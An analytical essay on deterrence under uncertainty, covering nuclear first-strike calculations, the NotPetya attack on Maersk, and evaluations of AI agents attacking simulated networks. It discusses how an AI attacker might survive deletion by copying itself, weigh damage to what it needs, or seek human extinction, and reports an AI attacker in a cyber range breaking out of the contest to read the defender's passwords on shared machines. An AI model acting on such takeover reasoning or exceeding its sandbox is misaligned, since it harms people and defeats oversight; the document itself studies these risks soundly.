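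*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defense research institute NIDS, describes a similar "optimistic" position, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because a small chance of retaliation is enough. Americans have used the argument to calm fears about their own forces. In the late 1970s many worried that new Soviet missiles, each with several warheads, could destroy most American land-based missiles. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Scientific American, 1983), Bunn and Tsipis analyzed the uncertainties in such an attack and concluded that people had exaggerated the danger. They also noted that land-based missiles made up only a quarter of American strategic forces.

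A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, shows how much work the uncertainty does. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. If waiting is safe, the attacker should strike only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If we ignore I, which is small compared with the damage from a nuclear war, an attacker with a 5% chance of success can expect to gain from a strike only if the prize is worth about 20 times the damage it would suffer from failure. At a 37% chance, the prize must be worth 1.7 times the damage, and at 90%, only about a tenth of it. Small doubts about success therefore don't deter an attacker that values the prize highly enough.

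Wu supports this with the example of 1969, when China had only a handful of weapons and the Soviet Union threatened it with nuclear attack. He thinks the threat showed that uncertainty deters only if it is high enough. The superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed a new missile in the mid-1970s.

The absence of nuclear first strikes can't prove that uncertainty prevented them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not use them to disarm or conquer the Soviet Union, which could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' reluctance to start another war or to look like aggressors. The same reluctance may partly explain the peace that followed.

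### More accurate missiles and better sensors

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is removing the attacker's doubts. "Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Countries protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. Lieber and Press think accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors are making hiding less effective, and reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

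*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If misses are independent, an attacker needed 49 of these warheads in 1985 and two in 2017 for a 99% chance of destroying one silo. In 2017 it could fire 400 warheads at 200 silos, two at each, and expect two silos to survive.

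Lieber and Press therefore oppose further cuts in nuclear arsenals, which would leave an attacker fewer targets to destroy. The table supports this part of their argument. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each target, cutting the number of targets from 200 to 100 raises the chance of destroying them all from 13% to 37%.

The vulnerability of hidden weapons is harder to judge. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy accepts that the Americans were better at this than most people realize, partly because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but he says the United States never came close to being capable of a splendid first strike. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to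 think that American submarines had become vulnerable.

Critics also dispute other parts of the case. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* uses published data on missile accuracy and silo strength to argue that American silos would protect their missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow Chinese missile trucks continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he thought the huge American arsenal might destroy the trucks anyway, so neither country could be fully confident of the outcome.

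Lieber and Press concede that a country can still deploy forces that would survive a first strike, but they claim that this has become harder, especially for weaker countries with small arsenals. This is a weaker claim than that deterrence has ended, and the criticism about American submarines does not undermine most of it.

### Whether AI could find everything

Truck-mounted missiles look like the easier problem for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and Winter-Levy suggests that software trained on pictures of the trucks could sort through this material. An attacker can bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads it needs. But the defender can hang nets over roads, build decoys and drive the trucks faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

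Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Algorithms can extract only so much information from noise, and a detector sensitive enough to catch every submarine will also raise many false alarms. New sensors also tend to help the defender first, because they are easier to install and maintain near home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to their own coasts, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. The United States also has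 fewer submarines to hunt them, down from 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in its whole fleet in 2022.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large AI lead could make a first strike realistic by the mid-2030s, mainly because AI would make defenses against retaliation cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles can always afford to add more. If AI does most of the engineering and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and the advantage shifts to the country building interceptors. The same savings could pay for dense networks of radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

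Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, which show how much of their spending goes on work that AI might do. This is reasonable evidence that aerospace hardware could get cheaper, but it doesn't show that the system would find every submarine. Having many cheap satellites and interceptors reduces independent misses, but it helps less with an error common to every satellite, such as a design that assumes submarines always leave a visible wake. Interceptors could stop some of the missiles from submarines the satellites missed, unless their design also included a wrong assumption about what enemy decoys look like.

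AI could also add to the attacker's doubts. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports analyst Edward Geist's view that AI may serve as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. If an AI system indicated that it had located every enemy weapon, a leader would have to consider whether the enemy had used AI to plant the evidence.

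Much depends on how quickly each side adapts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that AI is unlikely to break deterrence if progress is gradual, but that very rapid progress could create dangerous periods before other countries respond. Here the correction interval is measured in years of building and training. A defender would see an enemy deploying large numbers of interceptors and have time to react, but it might never notice new software that found its missile trucks in data the enemy already had. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise strike in peacetime the most feasible kind, so an attacker might not wait for a crisis that would put the defender on alert. Even so, a leader would have to risk their country on an untried system.

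### Attackers with less to lose, and false alarms

In the formula, uncertainty deters because the attacker fears D. If D is zero, the required prize falls to I/π, and even an attack with a 5% chance of success may be worth trying. D might be close to zero for a ruler who expects to lose power and be killed anyway. It might also be close to zero for an AI that did not care about the cities it put at risk, although such an AI would probably still need power stations and computers. An AI that wanted people dead might welcome the retaliation. An AI attacker's fear of loss therefore depends on its goals and on what it needs to keep running, and defenders cannot safely make assumptions about either.

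The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that leaders think there is a 50% chance that the enemy will attack them first and cause the same damage D. With a 37% chance of success, the prize needed to justify attacking falls from 1.7 times D to about 0.4 times D. Each side's fear of the other's first strike can therefore give both a reason to attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting is not safe in the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks, because a country that holds back is still exposed to a disaster caused by a rival's AI.

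Such fears already affect nuclear policy. The Center for Global Security Research's *2025 Net Assessment Workshop Summary* (2026) reports that Russia and China still appear to consider themselves vulnerable to an American first strike, despite more than a decade of expanding and modernizing their forces. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI makes such strikes easier, all nuclear powers will move closer to hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Pimpale expects countries to react this way before anyone finishes building the new systems.

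A country can save its silo-based missiles from an attack by launching them before the enemy's warheads land, but according to War on the Rocks this gives an American president between zero and 20 minutes to decide whether a warning is real. According to the same source, a bear on an airbase fence caused a false alarm during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 that nearly sent nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft into the air. If a launch policy carried a 0.5% chance each year of a mistaken launch (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 22%. This kind of unpredictability protects nobody, since a mistaken launch would bring retaliation just as a planned one would.

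Automation can make a nuclear second strike more certain, but it can also raise the risk of launching one by mistake. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that automated systems would be less likely to miss a real attack and would ensure retaliation even if the attack destroyed the command network, but it rejects handing nuclear decisions to machines. Even a system that only gives advice can mislead leaders. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), call this a valuable first step and say that much work remains.

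## The NotPetya malware of 2017

An attacker who only wants to do damage can miss many targets and still succeed, whereas a nuclear first strike can fail because one submarine survives. On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware began wrecking computers in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, says it reached at least 65 countries and gives an estimate of $10 billion in damage. This time the defenders were the ones relying on a long plan, because a bank or a shipping company needs thousands of machines to keep working together, and the attacker only had to disrupt them.

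In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) quotes the White House calling the attack "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history." In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* notes that the charges are only accusations.

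### From tax software to the rest of the world

The attackers broke into the systems of the company that made M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that businesses used to file their taxes. They hid a back door in an update that customers began downloading on 22 June. Five days later they released NotPetya, which copied itself from machine to machine using stolen passwords and known weaknesses in Windows. It scrambled each computer's data and displayed a fake ransom demand. According to ESET (2017), a cybersecurity company that analyzed the malware, the attackers could not have given a working key even to victims who paid.

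Ukrainian organizations suffered about 75% of the reported infections. TechCentral's list of victims includes airports, railways, large banks, energy companies and the closed Chernobyl nuclear plant, where technicians had to monitor radiation manually.

ESET links the same group to earlier attacks on Ukrainian financial institutions in December 2016 and early 2017, and to another program that the group spread through M.E.Doc in May. ESET thinks the May attack either fell short of its goal or was a test. The program spread so little that ESET wrongly assumed the attackers had tricked individual users with fake messages. ESET published a tool for recovering the files, and few people took much notice. The defenders repaired the damage without discovering how the attackers were getting in, and the attackers used the same route again five weeks later.

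NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through private network connections between Ukrainian offices and their foreign branches or business partners. ESET concluded that the attackers "apparently underestimated" how far it could spread, and that it "went out of control." Unlike the earlier WannaCry malware, NotPetya used its main Windows weakness only against computers on the same local network, which supports ESET's view because it suggests the attackers may have wanted to limit its reach. But ESET was inferring their intentions from their code. The attackers may have known that foreign companies would suffer and not cared, or even wanted to frighten those companies away from Ukraine. If ESET is right, the attackers' problem was hidden information more than chaos in the strict sense, since a map of the connections would have shown them where the malware could go.

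The foreign victims included two hospitals in Pennsylvania, whose operator lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. American prosecutors say a drug manufacturer, a FedEx subsidiary and the hospital operator together lost nearly $1 billion.

### Seven minutes at Maersk

Maersk, a Danish shipping company that carries about a fifth of the world's trade, used M.E.Doc in its Ukrainian office. Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology at the time, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that NotPetya infected 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes and then "basically ran out of things to infect."

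If NotPetya spread at a steady rate from a single machine, the number of infected machines doubled about every 26 seconds. Only 23 machines would have been infected after two minutes and about 550 after four, and nearly four fifths of the infections would have come in the last minute. The real spread was probably less regular, but a defender would have had to respond within a few minutes to save most of the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, the network shutdown that Banks ordered took six to eight hours. That is at least fifty times as long as the malware needed. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

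Maersk was also unlucky. The day before the attack, an administrator with access to the whole network had logged on to the server that ran M.E.Doc, and NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials. Banks guesses that the malware would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had granted such access only for limited periods, as his previous employer did. Nobody can check that guess, but the login would have done much less harm under such a rule.

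The five days between the update and the attack gave defenders some chance to notice that something was wrong. Idaho National Laboratory identifies about twenty signs that staff could plausibly have spotted in that time, but its analysts compiled the list afterward, when they knew what to look for.

### The copy in Lagos

Maersk's worst loss was its domain controllers, the servers that hold a company's directory of users and machines and control who can log on. Without the directory, Maersk could not properly restart its network, even on new computers. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief the following year, says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that the malware took out both the primary and backup directory systems. Keeping several copies of the directory online protects a company against a fire or a broken disk, but NotPetya could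 reach every copy in the same way.

One copy survived because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos, Nigeria, had taken it offline. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and the company's jet collected him and the drive. Banks and Powell both name Lagos, although a well-known version of the story places the copy in Ghana. BTW Media traces the Ghana version to a journalist's reconstruction and cautions that it is not an official forensic report. Banks estimates that the drive saved up to four weeks. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell says the drive made the recovery possible.

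A lucky survivor like this is less surprising when there are many copies. Suppose a company keeps 100 copies of its directory, and each is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is offline when malware strikes is 63%. Even an attacker who only wants to cause damage therefore faces the nuclear attacker's problem if the damage has to be permanent. Maersk could have had the same protection without relying on luck by keeping one recent copy disconnected. The same calculation would apply to people trying to delete an AI that had copied itself to 100 places.

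### Ten days, five weeks or three months

ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* gives the best-known account of the company's recovery. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said this would normally take six months.

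Other accounts suggest the ten days covered only part of the work. Restoring the directory took nine days. Idaho National Laboratory says Maersk's global applications were back after 13 days and full recovery took several weeks. Deloitte, a consulting firm that helped with the recovery, says it took five weeks to rebuild the core systems and more than 60,000 laptops. Banks says the business was not fully back online for three months. His timetable in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* lists only 2,000 new laptops by the ninth day, which is hard to reconcile with 45,000 PCs by the tenth. Maersk probably got its most important systems running in about ten days and replaced most of the rest later.

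Meanwhile, Maersk's employees improvised. They formed WhatsApp groups on their own phones to share information and work out new procedures. Sales staff learned to set up computers to free technicians for other work. Maersk planned to send out new software on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Instead, it used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to send the software to those companies' local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. Banks thinks they agreed because the company had been open about the attack.

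According to Ti Insight, Snabe said that the volume of goods fell by only 20%. Banks says that 95% of containers arrived on time. Both men had reason to present the recovery favorably, and 17 of Maersk's port terminals had trouble with their cranes or gates. Still, the company kept moving a lot of cargo with almost none of its usual computers. Its goal was flexible, like the government's in Das and Yorke's model economy, because a container could be delivered even if its paperwork was missing.

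This improvisation depended on things that NotPetya had not damaged, such as ships, mobile phones, other companies' networks and about 10,000 outside workers. An attack that also disabled phone networks and the companies that came to help would have left far less to improvise with.

Maersk also sped up its response by installing software that disconnects a suspicious device without waiting for a person to decide. When a related piece of malware later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it affected no other device on the network. Banks acknowledges that the two attacks were not identical, so the new software may not fully explain the better outcome.

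### When the attacker only wants damage

The claim that chaos favors defenders assumes that the attacker wants a specific outcome. An attacker who wants to rule needs people to obey, equipment to work and rivals to stay out of the way. An attacker who is content with damage needs none of this and takes the disrupting role that defenders would otherwise have.

NotPetya supports the view that unpredictability favors the attacker, up to a point. An unexpected connection to a foreign network would disrupt many plans, but here it only added to the damage. The attackers did not need to know which companies would fail or in what order. If they only wanted to hurt companies that did business in Ukraine, even their mistakes helped them.

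But according to DW, the White House described NotPetya as part of a Russian effort to destabilize Ukraine. If that was the aim, wiping computers was only the first step, and the later steps depended on how Ukrainians reacted. Ukraine's government survived, and its army fought off Russia's attack on Kyiv less than five years later. John Demers, the senior American official who announced the charges against the six officers, said that Russia had caused enormous damage in pursuit of "small tactical advantages." He was speaking for the prosecution, but NotPetya did far more to interrupt business than to give Russia control over Ukraine.

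An AI attacker could therefore benefit from the disruption of a blackout but lose that advantage when it tried to govern afterward. If it only wanted to stop people from interfering for a week, damage alone might be enough. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would not need to govern, but its damage would have to be complete and permanent. A few survivors could defeat its plan, just as the disk in Lagos preserved Maersk's directory.

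### When the attacker needs what it damages

NotPetya also reached Russia. Fortune (2017) reports that the website of Rosneft, a huge state-controlled oil company, was down for at least two hours and that the company had to switch to a reserve system for managing production. Rosneft warned that the attack could have had serious consequences but said it had not stopped oil production or refining.

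NotPetya is weak evidence that uncontrolled damage deters or defeats an attacker. It shows that the damage can reach the attacker's own country, but the known harm to the Russian oil company Rosneft, whose reserve system worked, was small compared with the harm to Ukraine. Russia could tolerate an attack that spread too far because it depended little on the computers that NotPetya destroyed.

A simple formula shows how much this dependence matters. Let s be the share of the total damage that falls on things the attacker needs, b the attacker's gain from each dollar of damage elsewhere, and c its loss from each dollar of damage to those things. The attacker comes out ahead only if

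s < b / (b + c).

An attacker that cares equally about damage to its own side and damage elsewhere can accept up to half of the total falling on its own side. If it weighs a dollar of damage to its own side ten times as heavily as a dollar of damage elsewhere, the limit is about 9%. An attacker that doesn't care what it loses has no limit. But applying the limit requires estimating s, the share that will fall on the attacker's side, before the attack, and NotPetya's creators apparently had a poor idea of where their malware would spread. The formula also treats all damage to the attacker's side alike, although losing one essential power station could be worse than losing a thousand office computers.

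An AI would probably depend on computers far more than Russia did in 2017. It would need data centers, electricity and people or machines to maintain them, at least until it could do without human industry. Malware that spread like NotPetya might wipe the servers running the AI. Even if it spared them, it could stop deliveries of replacement chips and other parts they needed. When NotPetya took down Maersk's systems, the shipping company did not know what was in its containers, and one large European clothing retailer was in danger of running out of stock.

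Attackers who wipe a computer also lose the ability to spy on it, as S&P Global points out. ESET thinks the NotPetya attackers may also have used M.E.Doc's updates to spy on important targets. By releasing NotPetya, they drew attention to a back door they might have used for much longer. In Axelrod's terms, they used up a means of surprise, and it is not clear that the stakes that week were high enough to justify it.

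An attacker can try to protect what it needs by targeting more narrowly, but this requires accurate knowledge of the target and gives up some of the advantage of not caring where the damage falls. S&P Global describes the data-wiping programs in the later war in Ukraine as simpler and much more narrowly targeted than NotPetya. An AI running the intrusion itself might target more accurately than a program that copies itself blindly, since it could examine each network before wiping anything. It would still have to recognize which networks its own power supply depended on, and even the companies that owned those networks might not know.

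## AI attackers in cyber ranges, with and without defenders

Unlike NotPetya, which spread by a few fixed methods, an AI agent can study a network and switch approaches when one fails. Researchers test how well agents do this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attack and defense. These tests are the closest we have to a measurement of the hypothetical twenty-step attack, because they measure how often an AI attacker completes a long chain of steps. Most of the tests had no defenders, so only the difficulty of the task could stop the attacker.

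### Thirty-two steps with nobody watching

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called The Last Ones that simulates a company network of about 20 computers. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

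Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones.

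Ten attempts are too few to show how much Mythos Preview improved. A model with a constant 45% chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests and six or more in about another quarter.

If the steps are independent and equally hard, the formula for a chain of steps, P = pⁿ, gives the chance of success at each step as

p = P^(1/n).

In a 32-step attack, an attacker that finishes 30% of attempts succeeds at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% succeeds about 98.4% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the success rate of the whole attack.

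### What the average of 22 steps can show

A run that ended at its first failed step would complete, on average,

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

steps, which comes to about 18 when p is 96.3%. Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each. The formula predicts about 12 for the runs that fail.

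This may mean that failures tend to come late because the later steps are harder, or it may be luck, since an average over seven such runs would typically be off by about three steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes another model that kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If most runs get stuck at the same few hard steps, the assumption that every step is equally risky is wrong. AISI adds that the results don't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

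The average also doesn't show how well the model recovers from mistakes. After a mistake, the model could keep trying until it had used 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. The 96.3% is therefore the chance of eventually getting past a step. With one retry per step, the model would need to succeed on only 81% of its tries to reach that figure, and with nine retries, on only 28%.

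On a real network, each failed try might raise an alarm. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts, so AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Suppose the model succeeds on 81% of its tries and can retry each failed step once, which gives it a 30% chance of finishing the attack. If each try also carries a 5% risk of detection (an invented figure), and detection ends the attack, that chance falls to less than 5%.

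### A harder network that still had no defenders

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, and the attacker must gain administrative control of the research systems. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including automated protection on its computers, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

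AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated technical problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still solve the range in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in twenty.

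These runs are better evidence of recovery than the average from The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI describing models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement on a separate test that includes recovering from failures partway through an attack, with success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

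But Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, responding to the attack. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, and the network lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes a caution from Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency. He said the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

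A security team would have had some time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. Suppose a team reviews its alerts every hour and has a 20% chance of noticing the attack at each review. It would catch a 15-hour attack about 96% of the time and the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about 67% of the time. A team that reviewed its alerts once a day would usually miss both attacks. These odds assume that the reviews are independent and that the team can recognize the attacker's method.

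### Arguments about attack and defense in cyberspace

Scholars were debating whether computer networks favor attackers long before AI could run an attack. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He found that scholars lean toward the attacker but don't all agree. He concluded that there is no single answer, because AI will strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others.

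Two arguments on his lists, that attackers must get through every defense and that they need only one success, can both be true even though they seem to conflict. As in the twenty-step example, the first describes the steps within an attempt and the second describes a series of attempts. Attackers therefore benefit when attempts take fewer resources, and defenders benefit when they can notice and respond during an attempt.

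Another argument on Lohn's list is that defense requires reliability. An attacker can break things freely on someone else's network, but a hospital that shuts down its own computers to keep an intruder out creates another emergency. Reliability has mattered a great deal in tests with AI defenders.

### Twenty-three contests between AI teams

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, a website for practicing hacking. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one AI agent attacking and another defending, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Teams earned points for finding hidden data on the opponent's computer and for keeping their own services running.

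Across the 46 teams, 54.3% of defenders fixed at least one vulnerability, while only 28.3% of attackers broke in. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But only 23.9% of defenders fixed a vulnerability and kept all their services available, and only 15.2% also kept the attacker out. Chance could explain the difference between either of these figures and the attackers' 28.3%.

Of the eleven contests that had a winner, teams won only three by finding hidden data. They won the other eight by keeping their services up more reliably than their opponents did, so a team could lose because of a clumsy repair even if nobody broke in.

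The study's results are weak evidence for either side, though it presents them as evidence against the claim that AI favors attackers. With 46 teams, a moderate advantage could easily go undetected, so the lack of a clear difference does not mean that attack and defense are equal. The comparison also sets a higher standard for defenders, who had to fix a vulnerability to count as successful. Attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 computers. In seven of those cases, the defender had fixed something and kept everything running. In the other 26, the defender had either fixed nothing or failed to keep everything running. Fifteen minutes was not long enough for most of these attackers, and newer models can work for much longer.

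### "To 55%" or "by 55%"

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers on larger networks, with and without AI defenders. In the tests with defenders, the attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organization can run on its own computers.

The paper says that defenders reduced attacker success "to 0–55%," but *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same team, says "by 0–55%." If an attacker always succeeds without a defender, the first wording means that it succeeds at most 55% of the time against one, and the second means that it succeeds at least 45% of the time.

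The detailed results support a reduction "to" 55% of the original number. On a simulated enterprise network, the defender cut the number of computers the attacker captured from 11 to 6, a 45% reduction. This upper limit leaves out the weaker defenses the study also tested. On two of the networks, the attacker's goal was to find hidden items called flags.

| Network and defense | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
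|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, one defended | 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 computers, all defended | 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 computers, one defended | 20 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 computers, all defended | 20 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Enterprise network | 11 computers captured | 6 | 11 |
| Military network | 16 computers captured | 0 | 0 |

Defending one computer out of 30 made almost no difference, because the attacker went around it. On the enterprise network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini then left most of the weaknesses in place and accidentally locked itself out of its own computer. It responded less effectively than Opus despite detecting the attacker sooner, so a short correction interval helps only a defender that knows what to correct.

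The defenders that stopped every attack on the 30-computer network did so by making every server unreachable, which would have counted as a failure under the rules of the 15-minute contests. An attacker who wanted the servers down, like the creators of NotPetya, would still have gotten that result.

The attacker captured no computers on the defended military network partly because it had less time. Without a defender, Claude Opus 4.6 took about 48 hours over several sessions to capture 16 computers, and it had captured only three by the end of its first session, which lasted four hours and ten minutes. The defended runs lasted less than five hours with alias2-mini as the defender and less than seven with Claude Opus 4.6. The alias2-mini result should therefore be compared with the three computers captured in the first session rather than with all 16. Alias2-mini also put its new protections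 on the wrong machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 defended the military network more actively. It noticed the attack after 32 minutes and completely blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for a way around the block and did not find one. On the enterprise network, the same model changed many passwords but left its own monitoring system poorly secured, and the attacker used that system to undo much of the defender's work. The attack still took 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes. Those eight extra hours could be decisive if a human security team arrives in the morning, but this network had no such team.

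The defenders also started with large advantages. On the enterprise and military networks they had a 30-minute head start, and they had administrative passwords and full knowledge of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so their results probably overstate how easily a defender would detect a real intruder.

When blocked, the attacker sometimes went outside the contest and attacked the computers that ran the range. In one case, it read the defender's instructions, including passwords, on a machine that both agents shared. The researchers had to rewrite the attacker's rules and put the agents on separate machines. AISI also published an incident report about one of its own range exercises, which covered 122 runs. A defender's plans for protecting the network may not cover attacks on the equipment it runs on.

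Many of the researchers behind these studies have a commercial interest in the results. They work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplies simulated networks to governments and companies. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that tests need active defenders and that smaller models like alias2-mini can be competent defenders, and both conclusions would help sell the companies' products. The researchers did publish alias2-mini's failures in detail, which makes their other findings more credible, but nobody without a stake in the products appears to have repeated the tests.

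### Ten losses on one network and none on the other

In the follow-up paper, Balassone and colleagues did 20 more runs on the same kinds of network. They told the attacker to imitate each of five known hacking groups and set it against the same two defender models. The attacker broke into the enterprise network in all ten runs, capturing between 2 and 12 computers each time. On the military network, all ten runs ended in a successful defense or a stalemate. Neither the hacking group nor the defender model changed which side came out ahead on either network.

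Something about the network that persisted from run to run decided the outcome, like the hidden defense in the twenty-step example that no number of attempts could overcome. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, a split this clean would happen about once in a million times. An analyst who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the attacker had a 50% chance and would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts.

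Each run lasted about six hours, including the defender's head start, while the undefended attacker in the earlier study needed 48 hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and kept repeating the same scans. That may be true of Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took seven times as long as these runs and succeeded, so a longer test with a newer model might have a different result.

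### What a cheaper attempt is worth

AI has made attempts at this kind of attack very cheap. Help Net Security reports a median cost per run on Zero Energy of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for 59 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra or 23 with GPT-6 Astra. If each run independently had a 5% chance of success against a real target, the chance of at least one success would be 95% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% with GPT-6 Astra.

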